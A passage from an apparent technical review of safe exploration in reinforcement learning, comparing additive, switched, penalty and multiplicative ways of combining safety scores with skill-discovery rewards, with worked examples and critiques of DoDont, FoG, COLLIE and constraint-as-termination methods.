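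This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the growing weight, because SRSD and HaSD also differ in their feedback, and feedback given as comparisons already works poorly when people want four or more kinds of behaviour. A direct test would run SRSD once with a growing weight and once with a fixed one. The experiments do show a drawback to summing several learned rewards. The sum is noisy, which makes it harder for the agent to predict its future return. Hussonnois and colleagues got significantly better results when the agent predicted a whole distribution of returns instead of only the average.

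### Switching a reward on and off

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, introduced SMERL to teach a robot several ways of doing the same task, so that it has an alternative if an obstacle blocks one of them. The agent always receives the task reward, but the diversity reward only when it does the task well enough:

r_SMERL = r_task + α · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · r_div

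The bracket equals 1 if the return R is within ε of R*, and 0 otherwise. To find R*, Kumar and colleagues first train an agent on the task reward alone and use its return. In the main experiments, they set ε to 10% of that return and α to 10.

Kumar and colleagues also tested plain addition of the same two rewards, for which the best weight was 0.5. SMERL can use a weight 20 times larger because the diversity reward disappears when the agent neglects the task. They then exposed the trained robots to obstacles, pushes and motor failures. Plain addition did about as well as SMERL or worse in most tests, though it did better for a two-legged walker with failing motors. Its results were also sensitive to the weight, and SMERL's robustness depended noticeably on the threshold ε.

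The learned safety term can replace the task reward, as in the SMERL version that Hussonnois and colleagues tested with preferences. Suppose the robot at the boundary has an episode of 100 steps. Standing on safe ground the whole time gives a total safety score of 90, so with ε at 10% the threshold is 81. Each step in the hazard lowers the total by 0.8. The robot can therefore spend 11 steps in the hazard and keep its exploration reward, but with a twelfth it would lose that reward for the entire episode. With α = 10, it gains by using all 11. The switch effectively limits the number of unsafe steps, and making the exploration reward three times larger would not raise that limit.

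The threshold is only as reliable as the learned term it depends on. When Hussonnois and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons, SMERL with preferences deteriorated more than HaSD. They attribute this to SMERL's first goal of maximising the learned reward, which was poorly approximated from so few comparisons.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) warn in *DGPO* that simply summing task and diversity rewards may perform poorly, so they switch each one on and off. While the strategies are too similar, the agent receives only the diversity reward. Once they differ enough, the agent receives the task reward, and the diversity reward is added back when the task return reaches a target. In two multi-agent tasks with several best solutions, DGPO and an older method, RSPO, both found all of them, but DGPO was more than 1.7 times as fast in the easier task and 15 times as fast in the harder one.

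Chen and colleagues did not design this scheme for safety, and using it for that purpose would be risky. If the safety term replaced the task reward, it would have no effect until the skills were different enough. The agent would therefore have no incentive to avoid hazards early in training, when it has the least experience with them.

### A learned penalty for danger

A designer can subtract a penalty for dangerous steps instead of rewarding safe ones. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) uses a learned penalty because an agent can forget its accidents. As the agent improves, accidents become rare in its stored experience, the network loses what it learned from them, and the agent repeats them. A large negative reward for an accident doesn't prevent this once the relevant experience is no longer stored.

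Their method trains a separate network F(s), the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It keeps the dangerous states permanently and trains F on equal numbers of both kinds. The agent then learns from

r − λ · F(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, is the weight. If 1 − F serves as the safety score f, this equals r + λ · f − λ, so it is ordinary addition with a constant. The constant matters here because a catastrophe can end the episode. In the penalty form, a safe step costs nothing, while without the constant it would earn a survival bonus of up to λ.

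Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also makes F overestimate rare dangers. Suppose that 1% of all stored states are dangerous, and that one state precedes a catastrophe in 1% of visits, the average rate. In the balanced data, this state appears equally often among the dangerous and safe examples, so F converges to 0.5 for it and the agent receives half the full penalty. The effective penalty therefore depends on how rare catastrophes are, as well as on λ.

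In Adventure Seeker, a toy problem, the agent earns more the higher it climbs on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The reward is at most 1 per step, and Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes, while the ordinary agent kept falling periodically. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, a warning five steps ahead often came too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning to 20 steps.

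Lipton and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in three Atari games and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three. It also reduced the number of lost lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as without it. They suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that trades lives for points. A fixed penalty allows such a trade whenever the points are worth more than the penalty.

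Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. With an accurate fear model, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most λε. For ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005. For λ = 40, it could be 0.4, out of a maximum reward of 1. This result limits the harm from too large a penalty, but designers can't use it to work out how large the penalty must be to prevent accidents.

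### How large a penalty must be

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy avoid failure wherever possible while still earning as much as the best safe policy. The proof covers deterministic systems with bounded rewards, in which failure is permanent. Any larger penalty has the same effect in theory, but in practice a very large one can impair exploration and cause numerical problems. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

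Thomas and colleagues derive an explicit value. They assume that an unsafe state is permanent and gives a reward of −C at every later step. Some states are not unsafe themselves but make a violation unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake. Thomas and colleagues assume that the violation then follows within H steps. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever:

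(r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H) / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, it can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is therefore certain to be better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The METRA reward lies between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 1.21. The agent receives this penalty at every step after the violation, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 121. If the violation can take 50 steps to occur, the equivalent single penalty rises to about 231, because the agent collects exploration reward for longer and discounts the penalty more.

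The formula requires the range of the reward, which is known for METRA but not for a novelty bonus based on prediction error. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recomputes C during training from the rewards seen so far. The proof also requires that every state be either safe or unsafe and that the agent be unable to undo a failure. It therefore doesn't cover a hazard area that a robot can cross, or a learned score with many values between 0 and 1.

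In many environments, chance also plays a part, and even the most careful agent sometimes fails. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of failure. If an unsafe state ends the episode, they propose a reward there just below

(R_min − R_max) · D / K

D is the largest average number of steps that any policy takes to finish an episode. K measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. With rewards from −0.1 to 1, D = 20 and K = 1, the reward for failure must be below −22. If K is 0.5 instead, it must be below −44, because the agent has less control over the outcome and a smaller improvement in safety must outweigh the same amount of task reward.

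The theorem has two weaknesses. First, K is by definition 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, for example when two safe routes lead to the goal, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. Second, Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty below the formula's value leaves the best policy unsafe, but some smaller penalties still produced safe policies in their four-state example. The formula therefore gives at most a sufficient penalty, not the smallest one.

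D and K are hard for an agent to measure, so the practical algorithm instead uses the difference between the lowest and highest returns the agent has predicted so far. This estimate leaves out K, but the penalty can keep growing when the agent fails again. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaced one in four of the agent's actions. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed learning.

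## Multiplying the exploration reward by a safety score

A bonus or penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the exploration reward, and a designer often can't know in advance how large that is. The product f(s′) · r scales the exploration reward r by the safety score f(s′), so the score doesn't have to outweigh the reward. DoDont, FoG and COLLIE all multiply the METRA reward this way. Kim and colleagues, who developed DoDont, arrived at the product by first using the score to change how the agent measures distance.

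### The score as a limit on distance

METRA pays the agent for moving through the learned space φ and lets φ change by at most 1 per step. The limit doesn't have to be 1. Kim and colleagues point out that any non-negative function of two states can take its place. DoDont uses p(s, s′), the output of the classifier trained on "do" and "don't" videos:

maximise Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z

subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ p(s, s′) for every pair of adjacent states

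The reward formula is still METRA's, but each step can now earn at most its safety score. On the floor with two areas, ten steps in the assigned direction can earn the robot up to 9 in the safe area, where each step scores 0.9, and up to 1 in the hazard area, where each step scores 0.1. In φ's space, the hazard area shrinks to a ninth of the length of a safe area that has the same length on the floor.

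Training repeats three updates. The first changes φ so as to increase the average of

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z + λ · min(ε, p(s, s′) − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖)

over stored steps. If φ changes by more than the score allows, the last bracket is negative and the objective falls by λ times the excess. The small number ε, set to 0.001, caps the benefit of staying below the limit, so φ gains almost nothing by shrinking further than it must. The second update raises λ if φ exceeds the limit on average and lowers it otherwise. The third trains the policy on the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

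*Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) reports that when METRA was trained on Ant for 20 million steps, METRA's limit of 1 held on average but not for every pair of adjacent states. If DoDont's limit behaves the same way, some hazardous steps earn more than their safety score should allow.

### From a limit to a factor

Kim and colleagues were more concerned about a delay. The score reaches the agent only through φ, and at the start of training φ has not yet learned to respect the limits. Until it has, a "don't" step can pay as much as a "do" step. They therefore took the score out of the limit and put it in front of the reward:

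maximise Σ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) · (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z

subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of adjacent states

Kim and colleagues present this multiplied reward as DoDont's final objective on their project page. Adding it to METRA takes one extra line of code, and the score affects the agent's reward from the first step, even while φ is still poor.

They compared the two forms on a simulated quadruped, with videos of running as "do" and videos of random actions as "don't". With the direct form, the robot learned the desired behaviour early in training. With the score as a limit, its running reward dropped at the start, and the robot then took a long time to learn to stand up again.

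The direct form has another advantage in COLLIE. The weight w(s) depends on distances in φ's space and changes whenever a person adds labels. If w also limited φ, each would keep changing the other. Luan and colleagues expected this to make training unstable.

### Are the two forms equivalent?

Kim and colleagues derive the second form from the first by a change of variables:

1. Start from the limit ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ p(s, s′).
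2. Define a rescaled map φ̃(s) = φ(s) / p(s, s′).
3. Rewrite the limit as ‖φ̃(s′) − φ̃(s)‖ ≤ 1.
4. Replace φ in the reward with p · φ̃, which puts the score in front.

The third step fails in general. Dividing the limit by p(s, s′) divides both φ(s′) and φ(s) by the same score. But by the definition in step 2, φ̃(s′) equals φ(s′) divided by the score of the following step, p(s′, s″). The substitution is exact only if the two scores are equal. For that to hold along every path, the score has to be constant wherever the agent can go, and a constant score cannot distinguish safe transitions from unsafe ones. The definition also gives a state several values of φ̃ if several next states are possible.

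COLLIE avoids that second problem because its weight depends on a single state. Luan and colleagues call their two objectives "nearly equivalent" and state the approximation openly: they assume that w is continuous, so that neighbouring states have almost the same weight. That isn't quite enough. Written out, the rescaled step is

φ(s′)/w(s′) − φ(s)/w(s) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))/w(s) + φ(s′) · (1/w(s′) − 1/w(s))

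The approximation drops the last term, which grows with φ(s′). Suppose a robot starts at φ = 0 and takes 100 steps of the maximum length over ground with a weight of 0.90, which brings it to φ = 90. The next step takes it to φ = 90.9, where the weight is 0.89. The rescaled position goes from 100 to 102.1, so the rescaled step is more than twice the limit of 1, although the weight changed by only 0.01. The mismatch is much larger at the edge of a hazard. After ten steps at a weight of 0.9, a step onto ground with a weight of 0.1 takes the rescaled position from 10 to 99.

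Yang and colleagues apply the same derivation in reverse to FoG and call the two forms equivalent. FoG's score is binary, so it jumps exactly where safety changes. The substitution also divides by zero when they give undesirable states a score of 0, as they usually do.

Using the safety score as a limit and using it as a factor give two different objectives. The rewards along a path still telescope when the score is a limit but generally don't when it is a factor, which changes how much reward an agent can collect by going around a loop. The derivation can't justify the direct form. But the direct form doesn't depend on the derivation, so it has to be judged by the incentives it creates and by its results.

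The implementations also differ in two ways. DoDont's pseudocode applies the safety weight only to the policy's reward and trains φ exactly as METRA does, while COLLIE also puts the weight into φ's training objective, which then gives less credit for representing movement through bad areas. In addition, FoG scores the state the robot reaches, while COLLIE scores the state it leaves. If the robot walks straight through a hazard, this only shifts the reduced reward by one step. But if entering the hazard ends the episode, COLLIE rewards that last step at the full rate for a safe state.

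### A ratio that does not depend on scale

In the example with two areas, a step in the assigned direction has an exploration reward of 1. That reward may shrink to 0.1 or grow to 10 when φ or a novelty bonus changes during training. For comparison, the last two columns use the additive combination with a weight of 2.

| Exploration reward | Product, safe area | Product, hazard area | Sum, safe area | Sum, hazard area |
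|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 11.8 | 10.2 |

The product is always nine times as large in the safe area as in the hazard, while the ratio for the sum falls from 6.3 to about 1.2. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. If the exploration reward triples everywhere, the product triples too, and the agent has no new reason to enter the hazard. With the sum, the same change required a larger weight.

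DoDont has one extra setting, a coefficient of 2 on the classifier's output. It multiplies the whole reward, so it doesn't change how policies rank by total reward. It could still affect training, because the learning algorithm also gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, and a larger reward makes that bonus relatively smaller. In the locomotion experiments, the algorithm adjusts the size of the bonus automatically, which should remove most of this effect.

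Scale invariance applies only when the exploration rewards for safe and hazardous behaviour change by the same factor. If rolling earned more than nine times the exploration reward of running, the agent would still roll. A novelty bonus creates such differences as the agent revisits states. With a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit, a first visit to a hazardous state earns 0.1 after multiplication, the same as the 81st visit to a safe one. Once the agent has visited every safe state within reach at least 81 times, a new hazardous state earns more.

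Multiplication also doesn't make standing still attractive. If the assigned direction points straight into the hazard, entering earns 0.1 per step and standing still earns 0. For most other directions that point into the hazard, a robot that can walk in any direction earns more by following the boundary on the safe side. If the assigned direction makes an angle θ with the boundary, each step along the boundary earns 0.9 · cos θ, which is more than 0.1 as long as θ is below about 84 degrees. Entering therefore earns more for only about 13 of the 180 degrees of directions that point into the hazard.

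### Preventing rolling and flipping

Kim and colleagues first tested whether DoDont could teach two simulated robots, the two-legged Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped, to run, using four random seeds for each experiment. They drew 48 random skills and measured how much ground the skills covered and how well they did on a standard reward for running, which DoDont never received. DoDont beat METRA on both measures with both robots. Quadruped ran upright with DoDont but rolled with METRA, and running took it further. Here the score steered the agent towards a better way of moving without reducing exploration.

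In a second test, the "don't" videos showed rolling or flipping instead of random actions. DoDont again learned to run and avoided both. SMERL and DGPO, the two methods that switch rewards on and off, used the same classifier but only stood upright near the starting point. The switching may not be the cause, since both methods reward skills for being easy to tell apart, and small differences are enough to earn that reward.

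A more informative comparison is between DoDont and a version of METRA whose reward Kim and colleagues multiplied by a hand-written score. Both methods multiply the rewards, so any difference in results comes from the score. For running, the hand-written score worked on Cheetah but not on Quadruped, which has more joints to control. For running without flipping, they subtracted a flipping reward from a running reward and shifted the result to keep it positive. This worked poorly on Cheetah, because running sometimes tilts the body enough to trigger the flipping term. Multiplication removes the need to weight the exploration reward against the score, but the designer still had to weight running against avoiding flips within the score.

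Yang and colleagues tested FoG on Cheetah with camera images as the agent's only input and CLIP as the source of the score. The results are averages over three runs:

- METRA flipped in more than 70% of test episodes.
- A version of DoDont whose video frames CLIP had sorted into "do" and "don't" flipped in 50%.
- DoDont flipped in more than 35%.
- FoG flipped least of the methods that learned to travel.

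These four methods covered similar distances, so FoG did not avoid flipping by moving less. An agent that received CLIP's score as its only reward also rarely flipped, but it hardly moved, as expected, since standing upright earns the full score at every step. When the score is multiplied by the exploration reward, the robot earns nothing unless it also moves.

The figure for DoDont comes from a setup that Kim and colleagues had deliberately avoided. They gave the agent the robot's numerical state and the classifier images with a plain floor. Yang and colleagues gave both the agent and the classifier images with a coloured floor, to match FoG's input, and the classifier learned to rely on the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture. The comparison shows that FoG works better with images alone, not that its way of combining rewards is better, since both methods use multiplication.

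COLLIE also reduced flipping on HalfCheetah, a similar robot whose state the agent receives as numbers. With 40 labelled segments, COLLIE reached a safe state coverage of 216, compared with 187 for METRA and 210 for COLLIE with a hand-made ideal score.

The score can measure something other than safety. Yang and colleagues used the sentences "The simulated humanoid robot is twisted" and "The simulated humanoid robot is stretched" to steer a humanoid towards twisted postures, which would be hard to define with a formula. Ten people compared videos of the two methods and judged the humanoid in FoG's videos to be more twisted 90% of the time. The humanoid still learned to move in different directions.

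### How far apart the scores must be

If the incentive depends on the ratio between good and bad scores, scores that are correct but too close together should fail. Two experiments support this.

Kim and colleagues tested a variant of DoDont that only encourages "do" behaviour, by raising every score below 0.5 to 0.5. The score can then change the exploration reward by at most a factor of two. On Quadruped, this variant lost running reward at the start and took a long time to recover. Kim and colleagues suspect that an agent can't avoid unwanted behaviour without a penalty for it. But the full method doesn't give negative rewards either, at least if the score is a probability. The variant removes the large difference in reward between a score near 1 and one near 0.

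FoG allows a more direct test, because its score is 1 for desirable states and α for all others. Yang and colleagues tried α values of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on Cheetah, and the robot flipped more often as α rose. A flipped robot still receives half the normal reward when α is 0.5, and four fifths when it is 0.8. The graded score that worked poorly for FoG differs even less between desirable and undesirable states.

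Both experiments support giving undesirable behaviour a low score, but a score of exactly 0 also removes the agent's reason to move at all in undesirable states.

### Keeping out of hazardous areas

Hand-written scores compare much better with learned ones when the goal is to avoid hazardous areas. When Kim and colleagues made the left side of the environment hazardous, DoDont mostly stayed on the right and explored it widely. But METRA also did very well when its reward was multiplied by a hand-written score of 1 on the right and 0 on the left. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Cheetah and Quadruped, FoG clearly preferred the safe areas, but the hand-written score did best. A learned score is therefore most useful when a designer can't say where the hazard is or has no access to the robot's position.

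Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE in more varied layouts. In Ant North, the safe area is a wedge that opens to the north of the starting point and covers a quarter of the plane. In Ant Range, it is a circle with a radius of 20. Ant trained for 16 million steps in each of five runs, and COLLIE received 40 labelled segments. "Online DoDont" is a version of DoDont whose classifier learns from the agent's own exploration instead of expert videos. The table gives safe state coverage and, in brackets, the share of visited places that were safe.

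| Method | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | −1,426 (20%) | −1,247 (24%) |
| Online DoDont | 1,307 (93%) | −428 (37%) |
| COLLIE | 1,333 (97%) | 362 (81%) |
| COLLIE with a hand-made ideal score | 1,381 (93%) | 621 (94%) |

METRA's 20% in Ant North is about what an agent would score if it ignored the boundary of the wedge, which covers a quarter of the plane. Coverage and share together imply that METRA visited roughly 500 safe places and COLLIE roughly 1,400. COLLIE used the capacity freed by dropping hazardous skills to explore the wedge more thoroughly.

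In Ant North, the three guided methods are too close to rank, since the results of single runs typically varied by 130 to 190. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that even larger gaps can be due to chance. COLLIE fades its weight in gradually, and Luan and colleagues compared several speeds. In Ant North, COLLIE reached 1,333 at the standard speed, 1,251 at twice that speed, and 1,120 without fading. They conclude that fading helps. By their stated settings, however, the standard fade ends after 2,000 rounds of training, which is also when the first labels arrive. If both counts start at the beginning of training, all three versions were identical in practice. In Ant Range, the gap between COLLIE and online DoDont is much larger than this variation between runs.

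Coverage alone can also be misleading. In Ant Hole, which has four round hazards, METRA scored 1,179 and COLLIE 1,149, but 75% of the places METRA visited were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. METRA entered roughly 600 hazardous places and COLLIE roughly 130, but METRA still scored higher because it visited more safe places. For a designer who cares about accidents, the share of safe places is a more useful measure, and the number of hazardous visits is better still.

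In Ant Hole, neither COLLIE nor online DoDont explored the ground behind the holes, even with the ideal score, so better labels wouldn't fix the problem. Luan and colleagues attribute this to METRA. A robot goes around the hole and then continues parallel to its assigned direction, because turning in behind the hole would reduce the distance it covers. Increasing z from 2 to 4 dimensions left the same gaps. Multiplication can make a place less rewarding, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to visit a safe place that METRA's reward gives it little incentive to visit.

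Even an accurate safety score is not always enough to keep exploration safe. In a harder test, a simulated car drove among randomly placed hazards in Safety Gym, and the ideal score led to a coverage of −21. Only 37% of the places the car visited were safe, compared with 28% for METRA.

Even a simple hazard can be difficult, as in Ant Range, where every straight line from the centre of the safe circle eventually leaves it. In the north task, by contrast, many skills can keep going forever on safe ground. A robot in Ant Range can follow the circle's edge until its assigned direction points straight outwards. It then earns nothing by standing still and a little by leaving, or nothing either way if the safety score outside is 0.

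Luan and colleagues also measured how useful the skills were without further training, and the results fit this explanation. The robot received 1 point per step plus its speed, and lost 20 for each step in the unsafe area. In Ant Range, the average skill scored −1,149 with METRA, −913 with COLLIE and −596 even with the ideal safety score. DIAYN, whose skills barely move, scored 210. COLLIE's best skill scored 674, so a user who can test the skills and pick one gets both safety and movement, but picking one at random would be less safe than using a robot that stands still.

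## Where multiplication fails: negative rewards, loops and zero scores

Multiplying by a safety score keeps the ratio between safe and hazardous rewards fixed, however large the exploration reward becomes. But a positive score can't change a reward's sign, and it shrinks losses as well as gains. A score of zero removes any gain or loss at that step.

### A smaller reward is still a reward

A robot at the boundary whose assigned direction points straight into the hazard earns a reward of 0.1 for entering and 0 for standing still. Entering would still earn more if the hazard's score were 0.001. If the score were exactly 0, both options would earn a reward of 0, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

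Even a score of 0 doesn't stop the robot if there is safe ground on the other side. If the hazard strip is ten steps wide and 50 steps are left in the episode, crossing earns 10 · 0.1 + 40 · 0.9 = 37. If the strip's score is 0, crossing still earns 36. Under addition, a weight above 6.25 kept the robot out of this strip, but no score between 0 and 1 can do that under multiplication. In the hazard, the robot loses at most the time it takes to cross. It will walk around the strip if that takes only a few extra steps, but if the detour takes ten or more, it earns no more than by walking straight through.

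Negative scores would penalize the robot for entering the hazard, but they would also reward it for walking backward through it. If the hazard has a score of −0.5, a step forward yields a reward of −0.5, while a step backward has an exploration reward of −1 and so yields −0.5 · −1 = 0.5. Kim and colleagues rescaled their hand-written scores to stay above zero because they treated the score as a distance, and this also prevents the robot from earning reward by walking backward.

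These incentives follow from the formula, and one experiment is consistent with them, although it doesn't isolate the cause. In the Safety Gym task, the car visited about 50 hazardous places and 30 safe ones, even though Luan and colleagues had given COLLIE an ideal score. These counts are inferred from the safe state coverage of −20.8 and the 37% share of safe places. The hazards stayed in the same positions throughout each run, so the car had time to learn where they were. A car that loses only a moment's reward in each small hazard may have little reason to steer around it.

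The result is also hard to interpret because the same calculation gives a total of 80 places each for LSD and DIAYN, whose skills barely move in the other tasks. Luan and colleagues divided the floor into much smaller squares here than elsewhere (0.01 units wide instead of 1), and the total may depend more on how they recorded positions than on how far the car drove. In this task, safe state coverage therefore seems to measure only the share of places that were safe, and it can't show whether the score also reduced exploration.

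### Penalties shrink too

Designers of robot controllers often subtract penalties from the reward, for example for high power use or jerky movement. Multiplying the whole reward by a low score also shrinks these penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a method called Constraints as Terminations.

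Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed the method for walking robots. The designer sets limits, such as a torque of at most 3 newton metres at each joint. At every step, the program computes

δ = the largest value, over all constraints i, of p_i · min(1, c_i / m_i)

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it keeps to the limit. The program sets m_i to a running average of the largest recent excess, and the designer chooses the maximum p_i. The result δ is a probability that the agent's stream of rewards ends at this step. The simulation itself continues. The program only multiplies the reward of this step, and of every later one, by 1 − δ, so the agent maximises the average of

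Σ γ^t · (1 − δ_0) · (1 − δ_1) · … · (1 − δ_t) · r_t

The product of the brackets is the probability that the stream has survived up to step t. A violation here reduces all future reward, whereas a safety score in DoDont or FoG scales the reward of a single step. With δ = 0.25, one violation leaves 75% of the later reward and ten leave 5.6%. If each step in the ten-step strip has δ = 0.25 and safe steps have δ = 0, crossing yields about 5.1 instead of the 50 it would yield without a hazard. Crossing is still better than standing still, which yields 0, but the robot now has a strong reason to take even a long detour.

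Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, which had to bring its gripper to a target position and orientation under lunar gravity. Suppose the reward is r⁺ − λψ, where r⁺ is the task reward, ψ the power the robot uses and λ the weight of the penalty. With the survival factor for the current step, this becomes

(1 − δ) · r⁺ − λ · (1 − δ) · ψ

With δ = 0.25, the penalty for each unit of power shrinks by a quarter. If the robot violates a hard constraint, one with p_i = 1, δ can reach 1, which removes the power penalty entirely. The power at a joint is its torque times its speed, and the constraints limit both, so a robot that breaks these limits tends to use more power while being penalized less for each unit.

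However, the survival factor reduces the task reward by the same proportion, so the violation itself increases the return only if the penalties outweigh the rewards. Suppose a robot early in training earns 0.2 per step for the task and incurs 0.5 in penalties. Over the next 100 steps, it would lose 30. If it breaks a hard constraint by falling over, the survival factor can drop to 0, which cancels the loss at this step and every later one, so the robot gets its best return by falling immediately.

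Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore require every term of the reward to be non-negative. They replace the penalty for power with a bonus, exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as ψ grows. A violation can then only reduce the robot's reward, because there are no losses for it to cancel. They also argue that this preserves the ranking of policies by power use. That claim is too strong, because the bonus, like the penalty, disappears when δ = 1, and the robot is again indifferent to how much power it uses.

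They write that the original method does not address the issue, but Chane-Sane and colleagues do assume non-negative rewards "for simplicity", without explaining what goes wrong otherwise. The lunar study also doesn't test the explanation, since all its policies used non-negative rewards, so the case against penalties under a survival factor rests on the formula.

The lunar experiments show that a survival factor can enforce hard constraints, since the fully constrained policy broke none in 5,000 simulated episodes. For soft constraints, p_i was at most 0.25. The robot exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without the soft constraints. But it exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away and an episode lasted ten seconds, so the robot could reach them only by moving at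 the limit throughout. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues consider these violations an expected result of soft constraints. The robot can give up some future reward to reach its target, as the robot at the strip does to cross.

### A loop that pays

The METRA reward also includes a penalty, because a step against the assigned direction earns −1. Under plain METRA, this penalty keeps loops from earning any net reward, but a low safety score reduces the penalty.

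The table shows this for the loop through both areas, with the robot's assigned direction again parallel to the boundary.

| Part of the loop | METRA reward | Reward times safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps forward, safe area | 10 | 9 |
| One step sideways into the hazard | 0 | 0 |
| Ten steps back, hazard area | −10 | −1 |
| One step sideways to the start | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 8 |

The loop should yield a total reward of 0, but it yields 8. The weighted rewards no longer telescope, because the way out and the way back have different weights. Discounting with γ = 0.99 only lowers the total to about 7.75. Lowering the hazard's score to 0 removes the penalty on the way back and raises the undiscounted total to 9.

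If the robot can keep walking straight ahead on safe ground, it has no reason to loop, because walking ahead earns 0.9 per step and the loop earns 8 in 22 steps, or about 0.36 per step. Looping earns more if the safe area ends ten steps ahead and the hazard continues beyond it. In a 200-step episode, the robot then earns 9 by walking to the edge and stopping, 28 by walking on into the hazard, and 72 by completing nine loops, which take 198 steps. When it loops, it spends half its time in the hazard, because that is the way back to the start of the safe area that loses the least reward.

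The same can happen without a hazard area if the score depends on posture. If running upright scores 0.9 and rolling scores 0.1, a robot earns 8 by running ten steps forward and rolling ten steps back over the same ground. The robot can then collect reward by alternating between running and rolling, even though the score was meant to prevent rolling.

This incentive follows from the formula, but Kim and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Luan and colleagues report no such loops in their experiments. Many of their tasks left plenty of safe ground, where a straight path yields more reward. Loops would also be hard to notice in their main measure, safe state coverage, because it counts each place once. A robot that circles through the same hazard nine times gets the same result as one that passes through it once.

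Using the score to limit how much φ can change per step, instead of as a factor, would prevent loops that yield net reward, because the rewards would still telescope. But it would also reduce the reward for walking on safe ground next to a hazard. If two points on the safe side of the boundary are ten steps apart, a route between them through the hazard takes twelve steps: one in, ten along and one out. φ may change by at most 0.1 in each. (A step out has the same limit as the reverse step in, because both connect the same two places.) The two points are therefore at most 1.2 apart in φ's space, so the robot can collect at most 1.2 by walking between them on safe ground. With the score as a factor, the same walk yields up to 9.

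### When a zero score stops learning

Giving undesirable states a score of α = 0 worked best for FoG on Cheetah, but α = 0.1 worked better when Yang and colleagues trained Quadruped not to flip. With α = 0, Quadruped flipped less than 20% of the time but almost always stayed near its starting point. Raising α to 0.1 stopped the flipping entirely, and Quadruped covered much more ground.

The formula suggests a reason why the milder score led to fewer flips. When α is 0, a robot on its back gets no reward however it moves. Its only incentive to get up is the reward it could earn once upright, which it can't learn about until it has managed to stand up and move. When α is 0.1, it gets a small reward for any movement in its assigned direction, so it keeps moving and is more likely to discover that moving upright earns ten times as much. Yang and colleagues did not test this mechanism and say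 only that a score of 0 may constrain exploration too much.

Chane-Sane and colleagues saw a more complete failure in simulations of their four-legged robot, Solo-12. The robot learned nothing and earned a total reward of 0 when they treated every constraint as hard, and also when any violation, however small, stopped all further reward. With the graded version of the method, the robot earned an average of 683 and exceeded its torque limit only 0.5% of the time. They suggest that the strict versions gave the robot no reward to learn from because an untrained robot always violates some constraint. This is plausible, since the robot had more than 60 constraints.

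The graded version can also fail. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) used it to train a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up, but the robot did not learn the task. They do not explain why, but they collected data from only one simulated robot at a time, whereas Chane-Sane and colleagues used 4,096 in parallel. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against the survival factor itself.

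Multiplying several scores makes zeros more common. Yang and colleagues trained a robot to avoid both flipping and the area on the right. The combined score was 1 if the state satisfied both conditions and α otherwise. With α = 0, this is the product of two binary scores. The robot learned not to flip but didn't learn to avoid the right side at all. They think that several conditions restrict exploration too much, so the agent may satisfy one and ignore the others, or stop moving. They describe these results as preliminary.

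Restricted exploration doesn't fully explain why the robot still went right. If the assigned direction points right, standing still and moving right through the forbidden area both earn a reward of 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. But with FoG, the robot had clearly preferred the safe side when that was the only condition, so this indifference can't be the whole explanation either.

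Graded scores have a milder version of the problem. A state with a fairly good score of 0.8 on each of five conditions has a product of only 0.33. With 60 conditions, even scores of 0.95 multiply to less than 0.05. Constraints as Terminations avoids this by using only the most severe violation at each step. But a robot already violating one constraint then loses nothing more by violating others less severely.

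### Repairs and their price

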